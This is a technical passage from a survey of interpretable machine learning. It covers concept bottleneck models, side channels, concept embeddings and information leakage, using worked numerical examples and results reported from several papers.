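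In these models, one patch "looks like" another when the encoder maps them to nearby vectors, and nothing forces that distance to agree with human judgement. Two patches showing red beaks may match because of their colour, their outline or the blurred leaves behind them, and the pair looks equally convincing in each case. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2022), who found a gap between the similarities people see and those the networks compute. Zimmermann and colleagues call the interpretability of these models deceptive for this reason. To find out what a match depends on, a researcher would have to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the beak, and see whether the score falls.

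### Readable policies for games

A model that plays a video game has to choose an action many times per second, using a rule called a policy. A standard frame from an Atari game has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. A two-stage model first turns the frame into a short list of objects and then applies rules or a decision tree to the list.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A made-up frame might give the following list, with vertical positions measured from the top of the screen.

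| Object | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Vertical movement since the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 90 | 60 | +3 |
| Own paddle | 140 | 52 | 0 |
| Opponent's paddle | 16 | 59 | +3 |

A readable policy could move the paddle down if the ball is more than 4 pixels below it, move it up if the ball is more than 4 pixels above it, and otherwise keep it still. Here the ball is 8 pixels below, so the paddle moves down. An ordinary decision tree would need the difference between the two positions as a separate feature, as with the two blood pressures.

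Training such a tree is harder than training a classifier, because nobody has labelled the right action for each frame. One solution is to first train a neural network to play, then fit the tree to its choices. But the tree will sometimes choose differently, and a single mistake can lead to positions that the network never reached, so the tree's training data doesn't include them. To correct this, the training program can let the tree play, record what the network would have done in each position, add those examples to the data and fit the tree again.

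Reading the policy can reveal a flaw that doesn't show in the score. Suppose the opponent is a simple program that always follows the ball. Its paddle's position is then a good substitute for the ball's, and a tree that compares the two paddles would also move down in the frame above, because the difference is 7. Both policies could win almost every game against this opponent. A reader would notice that one of them never uses the ball's position, and could predict that it would lose to an opponent that stands still. A network that plays from pixels could have the same flaw, but reading its weights would not reveal it, so somebody would have to think of testing the network against a different opponent.

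## How much accuracy the two-stage design still costs

A two-stage model can lose accuracy in three ways. The chosen concepts may omit information that the decision depends on, a problem called incompleteness. The first stage may predict the concepts wrongly. The transparent second stage may be too simple to use the concepts well. Each loss has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately.

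### Three parts of the gap

Four accuracies are enough to separate the losses:

- A₀ is the accuracy of an end-to-end model.
- A₁ is the best accuracy that any second stage, however complex, could reach with the true concepts.
- A₂ is the best accuracy that any second stage could reach with the predicted concepts.
- A₃ is the accuracy of the finished two-stage model.

The whole gap is then

A₀ − A₃ = (A₀ − A₁) + (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃).

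The equation always holds because A₁ and A₂ cancel out. The bracketed terms are, in order, the accuracy lost to missing information, to prediction errors and to the second stage's limits.

In an invented example, a camera inspects pens. Caps and barrels are red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. An ordinary pen passes if its cap and barrel match, but one pen in ten carries a star and passes only if the colours differ. The model's first stage predicts two concepts, "red cap" and "red barrel", and gets each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Its second stage is a scoring system.

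| What makes the decision | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect end-to-end model | 100% | |
| The best rule for the true colours | 90% | 10 points (missing information) |
| The best rule for the predicted colours | 82.4% | 7.6 points (prediction errors) |
| The best scoring system for the predicted colours | 66.2% | 16.2 points (limits of the second stage) |

The concepts leave out the star, so the best rule is to pass every pen whose colours match, which is wrong for one pen in ten. The predicted colours correctly show whether a pen's colours match if both predictions are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The rule gives the right answer when this match result is correct for an unstarred pen or incorrect for a starred one, so its accuracy is 0.905 × 0.9 + 0.095 × 0.1, or 82.4%.

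A scoring system can't represent "the colours match", so it gets one of the four combinations wrong. A decision tree with four leaves can represent it and would reach 82.4% accuracy. Nearly half of this model's accuracy loss therefore comes from using the wrong kind of glass-box model.

With real data, researchers can only estimate A₁ and A₂, for example by training a large network on the concepts. The split is also clearest for yes-or-no concepts. A score such as 0.62 can carry extra information, which makes prediction errors seem to reduce accuracy less than they do.

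### What the concepts leave out

Information theory gives a more general measure of incompleteness. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a program computes the predicted concepts Ĉ from the raw input X alone, then

I(Y;Ĉ) ≤ I(Y;X).

This is the data-processing inequality. In plain words, processing an image cannot create information about the answer that the image did not already contain.

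The incompleteness term, I(Y;X|C), is the information about Y that the raw input X adds when the true concepts C are already known. It is zero when the concepts are complete. In the pen example, the photograph provides the full bit needed to decide, and the two true colours provide 0.53 bits. The remaining 0.47 bits are the incompleteness, all due to the star. The predicted colours provide only 0.33 bits.

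Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available information about Y that the concepts capture. The pens score 0.53, where 1 means the set of concepts is complete. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) links leakage to incomplete concepts, because the predicted concept scores can then improve the answer by carrying information that the concepts lack.

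The accuracy loss from missing information can also be negative, because annotators may know things that the input does not show. Suppose that two equally common bird species differ only in belly colour, and that 60% of the photographs show the belly. A perfect end-to-end model identifies 80% of the birds, the 60% with a visible belly plus half of the rest by guessing. An annotator who copies the belly colour from a field guide labels every photograph correctly, so using the true concept gives 100% accuracy and the loss from missing information is −20 points. But the first stage has only the photograph, so it predicts the belly colour correctly 80% of the time, and the 20-point loss from prediction errors cancels the gain.

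In terms of information,

I(Y;X) − I(Y;C) = I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;C|X),

where the last term is what the annotators knew beyond the image. Havasi and colleagues found signs of this on the bird photographs. As they added groups of concepts, the completeness score reached 1 while accuracy from the true concepts was still rising. They explain that a concept such as belly colour can decide the species even when the photograph hides it.

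The data-processing inequality implies that no two-stage model can beat an end-to-end model that uses its input perfectly. Real networks don't use their input perfectly, so the knee X-ray bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues could beat its end-to-end counterpart, because its concept labels gave it extra guidance during training.

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested bottleneck models with both true and predicted concepts. They also trained versions with a side channel, an added route that carries information to the second stage without going through the named concepts. The table uses the side-channel version's accuracy, in per cent, as a stand-in for A₀. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

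| Task | Side channel | True concepts | Predicted concepts | Missing information | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 72 | 96 | 69 | −24 | +27 |
| Birds, labels shared by each species | 79 | 99 | 75 | −20 | +24 |
| Birds, separate labels per photograph | 76 | 37 | 47 | +39 | −10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 20 | 11 | +40 | +9 |

The same second stage processes the true and the predicted concepts, so the "missing information" column also includes any limits of that stage.

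The total gap is only three or four points on the knee task and on the bird task with shared labels, but it is the difference between two large numbers. In both tasks, the true concepts predict the answer better than the image does. Radiologists use the knee concepts to decide the grade, so the concept labels partly record how they judged a borderline X-ray. The bird labels describe the species as a whole.

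On CIFAR-100, the concepts are 20 broad groups of five classes each, so even with the correct group, picking the class is a one-in-five guess. Better concepts could raise accuracy far more than a better encoder, which would add at most nine points. When the birds are labeled separately, the predicted concepts give higher accuracy than the labels themselves. The individual labels are noisy, and a network trained on many of them probably averages out some of the noise.

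### How feature errors combine

The independent bird model of Koh and colleagues got each concept right 96.6% of the time on average. If all 112 concepts had that accuracy and their errors were independent, the model would get every concept right in 0.966¹¹², or about 2%, of the photographs. Havasi and colleagues trained similar models and counted how often all 112 were right at once:

| Bird model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
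|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Most of these figures are far above 2% because errors cluster. All crows share the same 112 labels, so a network that recognises a crow can get every concept right. If it mistakes the crow for a raven, it gets every concept that differs between the two species wrong. Photographs have 3.8 wrong concepts on average, so if about half have none, the other half average about seven.

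Redundancy also keeps species accuracy high. Eight yes-or-no concepts would be enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the model has 112. If two species differ in nine concepts, a second stage that picks the closest match can still tell them apart after any four errors. If they differ in only one or two, a single error can be enough to confuse them.

How much redundancy helps depends on the second stage. Suppose that three concepts are signs of the same disease, all three are present, and the first stage detects each one 90% of the time. A rule that requires all three succeeds in 72.9% of cases. A score that requires any two succeeds in 97.2%. These figures again assume independent errors. For an average of m concept scores whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the combined error is

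σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging ten concept scores removes 90% of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 45% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more concepts can never remove more than half. Errors may be correlated because, for example, a blurred photograph makes many scores less accurate at once.

The joint model with λ = 0.01 identifies 82.1% of the birds but gets all the concepts right in only one photograph in a thousand. Redundancy does not explain this combination, which Havasi and colleagues attribute to leakage.

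The last row of the table shows how to reduce prediction errors without leakage. An ordinary first stage predicts each concept separately, so it may give both "red wings" and "blue wings" a substantial probability when only one can be true. Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one after another, so that each prediction depends on the earlier ones. This raised the share of photographs with no concept errors from 68.0% to 81.4%, but training took about five times as long as for the ordinary models that pass on probabilities.

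Both models with yes-or-no concepts are also harder to interpret than an ordinary bottleneck. For each photograph, they sample 200 sets of concepts and average the resulting predictions, and their second stage is a neural network with 200 hidden units.

### A second stage that is too simple

The concepts are complete when the task is to add two handwritten digits, because the two digits determine the sum. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found that a linear second stage still fails at this task without a side channel.

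Their linear layer has a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. The output for "the sum is 5" must be yes for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 but no for 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. Together, the first two pairs use the same four digit scores as the last two, so no threshold can separate them, as with single pixels on the ring of twelve.

In this case the remedy keeps the model readable. Debot and Marra supplied rules from decision trees trained on the true digits, and a rule-based second stage became almost perfectly accurate without depending on the side channel. A linear layer could also solve the task if the model picked the sum s with the highest score. For digits a and b, the score 2s(a + b) − s² is highest when s is the correct sum. On the knee X-rays, a linear second stage lost almost no accuracy.

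### A bottleneck compared with a linear probe

Tapli and colleagues measured the remaining accuracy gap for bottlenecks with machine-generated concept labels. In the first stage of their framework, CBM-Suite, a small network with one hidden layer takes the output of an existing encoder and learns to reproduce a vision-language model's concept scores. A linear second stage then predicts the class. The main experiments use the ResNet-50 encoder and scores from SAIL, on 100 ImageNet classes and 365 kinds of place.

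| Model | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30% | 47.33% |
| Plain bottleneck | 82.27% | 33.64% |
| Distilled bottleneck | 85.47% | 35.44% |

The distilled bottleneck learns from the linear probe as well as from the correct labels. Let z be the probe's class scores for an image, and s the bottleneck's. Training first divides both by a temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

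p = softmax(z/T) and q = softmax(s/T).

It then adds the following term to the usual loss, with a weight β:

T² · Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The paper's printed formula omits the conversion into probabilities; this is the standard form. The sum is zero when the bottleneck gives every class k the same probability as the probe, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. A temperature above 1 shifts probability toward the less likely classes. If two classes score 4 and 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 2, which is the value used for both datasets. The factor T² offsets the weaker training signal at higher temperatures.

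Distillation closes 35% of the gap on ImageNet100 and 13% on Places365. It changes only the weights of the second stage, because the first stage has already finished training. The concept scores therefore contain the same information as before, so the 3.2 points gained on ImageNet100 had been lost to poorly chosen weights in the second stage, not to its form.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the hidden layer in the first stage. On ImageNet100, removing this layer raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy from 82.27% to 87.96% and the distilled one's to 90.37%, within a point of the probe's. Tapli and colleagues added the layer because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, which let earlier designs score well even with random words as concepts. A small gap in a purely linear model is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are good.

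The ImageNet100 list has 4,751 concepts, more than twice the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 provides, so the number of concepts is not what limits accuracy here.

Stronger encoders reduce the gap further. With the Perception Encoder and concept scores from the vision-language model SigLIP, the linear probe reaches 96.56% on ImageNet100 and the bottleneck 96.14%. But this comparison changes both the encoder and the source of the scores. The next table separates the two changes and gives the gap to the probe in brackets.

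| Encoder | Linear probe | Bottleneck with SAIL scores | Bottleneck with SigLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 85.56% (5.74) | 90.12% (1.18) |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 89.28% (3.44) | 91.74% (0.98) |
| Franca | 94.10% | 88.40% (5.70) | 93.68% (0.42) |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% (3.00) | 96.14% (0.42) |

Replacing ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder cuts the gap from 5.74 to 3.00 points if the scores still come from SAIL. Keeping ResNet-50 and changing only the scores cuts it to 1.18 points. A stronger encoder raises accuracy, but the source of the scores affects the gap more.

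The small gap with SigLIP may not mean that its concepts are better, because its scores might pass on general information about an image without measuring the named concepts well. On the entropy test for concept sets, SigLIP barely separates relevant concepts for ImageNet100 (4.494) from random strings (4.522), and the experiment that trained bottlenecks on random words used only SAIL. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

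The experiments also don't control for the sparsity of the second stage. Adding the distillation term to the loss reduces the influence of the penalty on large weights, so the distilled model may use more concepts per class. The baseline is a linear probe on a fixed encoder, and a network trained end to end might be more accurate.

Comparisons with earlier bottlenecks are even harder to interpret, because CBM-Suite uses its best encoder for each dataset and takes the older methods' results from their own papers. CBM-Suite reaches 54.64% accuracy on Places365, compared with 43.68% for the Label-Free method, and 81.56% on the full ImageNet, compared with 83.97% for LaBo.

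### Accuracy from side channels

When the concepts are incomplete, the most direct way to recover accuracy is to let other information through. The second stage then computes

ŷ = f(ĉ, z),

where ĉ holds the predicted concepts and z holds unnamed values that the model also computes from the image. On CIFAR-100, a side channel raised the accuracy of the model of Zabounidis and colleagues from 11% to 60%.

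To find out what the model was using, the team replaced either the concepts or the side channel with arbitrary values or values from a different image. They also tried three ways of making z independent of the concepts. The most effective penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between z and ĉ, which covers any kind of dependence, while the other two reduce only correlations.

| Model | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
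|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary side channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, no side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | |
| Birds, ordinary side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, with penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an ordinary side channel, random concepts reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only one point, so the model barely uses the named concepts it displays. The bird model behaves similarly even though its concepts are complete, which shows that a side channel can displace concepts that would have been sufficient.

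Correcting the concepts still raises the accuracy of the ordinary side-channel models, to 72% and 93%. A test that only supplies correct values would therefore miss the problem, and Zabounidis and colleagues recommend testing with random values as well.

The penalty works well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy stays at 60% and the model needs both the group and the extra information. It lowers accuracy by three points on birds and by five on knee X-rays, where the resulting 67% is below the 69% of a model with no side channel.

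Havasi and colleagues use yes-or-no values in their side channel and let the user switch it off. When it is off, a small network guesses those unnamed values from the concepts alone. A hospital could leave the channel on when accuracy matters most and switch it off when a doctor needs the complete list of reasons.

### Concept embeddings

A side channel can also run through the concepts themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. For every image and every concept i, the network computes a vector ĉᵢ⁺ for "present", a vector ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent" and a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The second stage receives the mixture

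ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · ĉᵢ⁻.

Suppose two photographs both have a probability of 0.9 for "black wings", and the "absent" vector is (0, 0.6) in both. If the "present" vectors are (1.0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8), the mixtures are (0.90, 0.24) and (0.27, 0.78). An ordinary bottleneck would pass on 0.9 for both photographs. These mixtures let the second stage distinguish the photographs, although a user sees the same concept with the same probability.

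To correct a concept, the user sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one vector in full. During training, the program makes such corrections at random for a quarter of the concepts so that the second stage learns to respond to them.

The extra capacity helps most when the concepts are incomplete. In a test on celebrity photographs, the models had six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six concepts allow only 64 combinations, so a bottleneck that passes on plain yes-or-no values can predict at most 64 of the classes. The embedding model was about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, vector-based models beat ordinary bottlenecks by up to 45 points.

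Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested a hybrid model that places unnamed values beside ordinary concept scores. The hybrid was accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect. Corrections had a strong effect on the embedding model, and they conclude that this model avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' bird model, the vectors for "white wings" cluster by species as well as by wing colour. In another of their experiments, the vectors for 28 concepts predicted the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid model. The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors are more interpretable, but it also means the vectors carry information about attributes other than the ones they are named after, which gives reason for doubt. The second stage is linear, but it weights many unnamed numbers for each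 concept.

### Measuring dependence on the side channel

Debot and Marra count concept embeddings as side channels, and propose a way to measure how far any such model depends on them:

1. Run the model normally and record its answer for each test image.
2. Replace the side channel with a value that is the same for every image, such as its average over the training data, and record the answers again.
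3. Count the share of images for which the answer stays the same.

This share is the Sidechannel Independence Score. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of ±2 percentage points for this example, but its formula gives about ±4.3. An interval of ±2 points would need roughly 4,600 images.

The independence score measures something different from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues. Suppose a side channel copies all the information in a complete set of concepts into one unnamed number, and the second stage uses only that number. The completeness score is 1 because the image adds no information beyond the concepts. But the model's answers depend entirely on a number that a reader can't interpret, and the independence score would reveal this.

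Debot and Marra found low scores for existing side-channel models trained only for accuracy, even on tasks where the concepts were sufficient. They then added a training penalty for any difference between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the side channel is replaced. Raising the penalty's weight makes the model depend more on its concepts but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

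When a linear second stage judged whether celebrities looked young, the penalty lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of its largest weights had belonged to unnamed side-channel values, but with the penalty they belonged to concepts such as "grey hair". On digit addition, by contrast, the linear second stage could be accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both.

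A high independence score can also be misleading. If 90% of the faces are young and the model nearly always answers "young", most answers stay the same whatever the side channel contains. The score also covers only information that bypasses the concepts, so it can't rule out leakage through the concept scores. Debot and Marra therefore converted each concept score to yes or no before the second stage.

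## Whether the extracted features mean what their names say

A concept's score can contain information that its name doesn't describe, even in a model with no side channel. In an invented example of this leakage, two equally common bird species both have red wings. The first stage gives "red wing" a score of 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.93 for every bird of species B. The second stage subtracts 0.92 from the score, multiplies the difference by 500, and predicts B if the result is positive.

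| Bird | "Red wing" score | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.91 | −5 | A |
| Species B | 0.93 | +5 | B |
| Either species, after a person sets the score to 1 | 1 | +40 | B |

The model identifies every bird correctly, and both scores correctly indicate a red wing. But wing colour can't distinguish these species, so it doesn't explain the prediction. If a person confirms that each wing is red by setting its score to 1, the model predicts species B for every bird and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

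A reader would notice a weight of 500. But if 112 concepts each differed by 0.02 between the species, weights of about 4.5 would separate the species just as clearly.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage by mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its score and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when the score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does:

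I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y).

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score contains more information about some other concept j than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

In the example, the true concept "red wing" provides 0 bits of information about the species, but the "red wing" score provides 1 bit. If only species B has a black tail, the score also provides 1 bit about "black tail", while the true concept still provides none.

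### Two tests from 2021

Koh and colleagues had found that corrections could harm a joint model trained with little weight on the concepts. To look for the cause, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The table gives root-mean-square errors in grades.

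| Source of the concept | Error with one concept (range over ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single score predicts the knee grade almost as well as all ten together, and far better than the true value of the concept it is named after. The score must therefore contain information about the grade that the concept lacks. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. They regard the sequential models as similar to the true concepts, but for nine of the ten concepts, the error is 0.02 to 0.09 lower with the sequential score than with the true value.

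Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for each concept's score. With both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They admit that saliency methods may not suit these models. The labels may also explain the result, since all photographs of a species have the same concept labels and a network can therefore infer the leg colour from the bird's head.

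Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur without joint training. They took handwritten digits, left out every 4 and 5, and trained a first stage to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both is always no, so the true concepts contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second stage trained afterwards on the two predicted probabilities still told odd from even with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

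The probabilities help because they depend on how far an image lies from the network's learned boundary for each concept. For example, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher probability of being a 4. Together, the two probabilities show roughly where an image lies among the others. An image's position along the single direction in which the images vary most predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the "is a 4" score has a correlation of −0.72 with that position.

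Leakage increases when a concept is missing. In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for the signs of only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, while a joint model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. The joint model's two concept scores also contained information about the third number, and each predicted that number's sign with an area of about 0.75.

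Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to hold the missing information, but what the unit learned varied between training runs, and the named scores still leaked. Removing the correlations between concepts didn't stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. A large weight in the second stage is therefore weak evidence that the concept itself matters. For example, a tremor score could strongly predict Parkinson's disease in a dataset where tremor itself is hardly related to it.

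### Leakage scores

Two methods from 2025 put a number on leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates what all the scores together reveal about the answer beyond the true concepts:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. To estimate it, a researcher trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then measures how much more certain the latter's predictions are. XGBoost gave the steadiest estimates. Most of the tests used artificial data, and a few estimates came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

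Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 1 for the "red wing" score. A similar score, ICL, compares how much information two predicted concepts share with how much the true ones share.

Tests on artificial three-dimensional shapes show why concept accuracy cannot detect leakage. Two models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the true concept values replaced all the predicted ones, one model stayed fully accurate and the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The models differed only in λ, the weight of the concept errors in joint training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

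Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's CTL score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the artificial shapes, and was 0.72 on birds. CTL can still miss leakage because it is calculated for one concept at a time, which leaves out information that appears only when two concept scores are combined. It is also zero when a concept score loses as much information through prediction errors as it gains through leakage.

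Parisini and colleagues then varied the design of the models. Leakage was higher when training gave the concepts little weight and when the concept scores were logits instead of probabilities. Raising the concept weight, λ, reduced leakage only to a certain level, and raising it further often disrupted training. Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A second stage that was too simple for the task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. If a linear second stage can't represent how concepts interact, joint training can build the interaction into the concept scores. Making the second stage easier to read can therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy. With independent training, the first stage can't compensate, so the model loses accuracy instead.

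Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, behaved differently from ordinary bottlenecks. Each vector contained more information about the other concepts when training gave more weight to the concepts. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts left these models' accuracy on the bird task almost unchanged. The vectors evidently contained most of the information that the missing concepts would have supplied.

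### Yes-or-no concepts

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage removes the leak in the opening example, because 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this fix on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the answer. A model that passed on unrounded scores was still highly accurate, while the rounded version fell to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

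Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no concepts eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat models that use them as leakage-free by definition, and measured leakage scores close to zero for these models on every dataset. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each defined by a random boundary, captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. They conclude that leakage may always be a problem.

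The disagreement is partly about how to define leakage. If the true value of a random concept helps predict the answer, the mutual-information definition doesn't count that as leakage, even though the concept explains nothing to a reader.

The training method also matters, because a second stage that learns from predicted concepts can learn to exploit the first stage's mistakes. This can't happen in Parisini and colleagues' yes-or-no models, where the second stage learns from the annotators' concepts. Suppose the first stage misses the red wing on every bird of species B because the photographs are dark. A second stage trained on its predictions can then learn that "no" for "red wing" means species B. An ordinary check of concept accuracy would reveal this problem, because half of the values are wrong. But with 112 concepts, a few errors in a pattern typical of each species could carry the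 same information without reducing concept accuracy much.

### Two linear stages in sequence

Many recent bottlenecks, including the Label-Free method, use a linear first stage on top of a fixed encoder. If z is the encoder's output, W_c the weights that compute the concepts and W_f the weights of the second stage, the class scores are

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z.

The whole model is therefore equivalent to a linear probe. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

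In a small example, the encoder returns two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best score for "gull" is 3z₁ + z₂. Two different sets of concepts give the same result:

| Concepts | Second stage | Score for "gull" |
|---|---|---|
| "grey back" = z₁ + z₂, "webbed feet" = z₁ − z₂ | 2 × "grey back" + "webbed feet" | 3z₁ + z₂ |
| "yeoxs" = 2z₁ + z₂, "mdacdbud" = z₁ | "yeoxs" + "mdacdbud" | 3z₁ + z₂ |

Tapli and colleagues used random strings, such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud", as concepts in a linear bottleneck. It reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, and so did a bottleneck that used words from an article on Roman law. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings had almost no effect on accuracy.

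A non-linear hidden layer added to the first stage was meant to prevent this. With that layer, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by roughly 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%, while guessing among 100 classes gives 1%. The non-linear model's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether its concepts are meaningful, but it keeps most of that accuracy when they are not.

A small set of concepts cannot reproduce every linear probe. Each class's weights in the combined classifier must be a weighted sum of the concept directions, which are the rows of W_c. With k concepts there are at most k independent directions, so the rank of W_f W_c is at most k. ResNet-50 returns 2,048 numbers and the experiment used 2,500 random strings, so the number of concepts did not restrict the classifier. With 22 concepts, the same encoder could not reproduce most linear classifiers. This limit protects the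 meaning of the concepts only if training fixes their directions before it uses the task labels. In joint training, one concept direction is enough for any yes-or-no task, because training can turn it towards the answer.

Sparsity is a tighter limit. Suppose each class may use only five concepts and the random strings act like random directions. In 2,048 dimensions, the best five of 2,500 random directions capture about 3% of the squared length of a given class's weights. Relevant concepts can capture much more, because a concept such as "grey back" may already point towards gulls. However, encoder outputs often vary mainly along fewer directions. With 100 effective dimensions, the best five of the 2,500 random directions would capture roughly 40%.

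The second stage in Tapli and colleagues' experiment already had an elastic-net penalty, which favours small and zero weights, so a penalty alone does not prevent the collapse. Strictly limiting each class to a few concepts would probably make random words fail in a linear bottleneck, unless the concept labels already contain the class, as they did in the object-detector method.

The collapse means that a linear bottleneck's high accuracy is no evidence that its features match their names. The names may still be correct, since a linear score for "grey back", fitted to careful human labels, may measure grey backs well.

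### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, argues that researchers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. His main example is a bird task with only 22 concepts:

| Model | Species accuracy | Average area under the ROC curve for concepts |
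|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck, independent training | 47.61% | 93.90% |
| Leaky model, with 500 unnamed values | 73.31% | 93.65% |

The leaky model gains almost 26 points, and its concept predictions are about as good as the strict model's. It also responds better to corrections.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the representation, R, to hold whatever the concepts leave out:

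I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

Localisation requires that the part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention on concept i replaces, adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the unnamed part that belongs to concept i, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. The "red wing" model meets neither condition. It keeps the information about species in the same number that a person overwrites when correcting the concept.

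To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training. The program sets every concept to its true value, runs the second stage again, and penalises any remaining error:

L_int = average of −log p(y | all concepts set to their true values).

With this loss, the "red wing" model could no longer use the difference between 0.91 and 0.93, because both scores become 1 during the extra run. It would have to store the difference between the species elsewhere. Adding the loss to a concept embedding model increased training time by only 10%.

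L_int directly encourages sufficiency but not localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the supplied concept value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one test, he trained a network with L_int but no penalty for wrong concept predictions. The 22 units set aside for interventions still came to predict their concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

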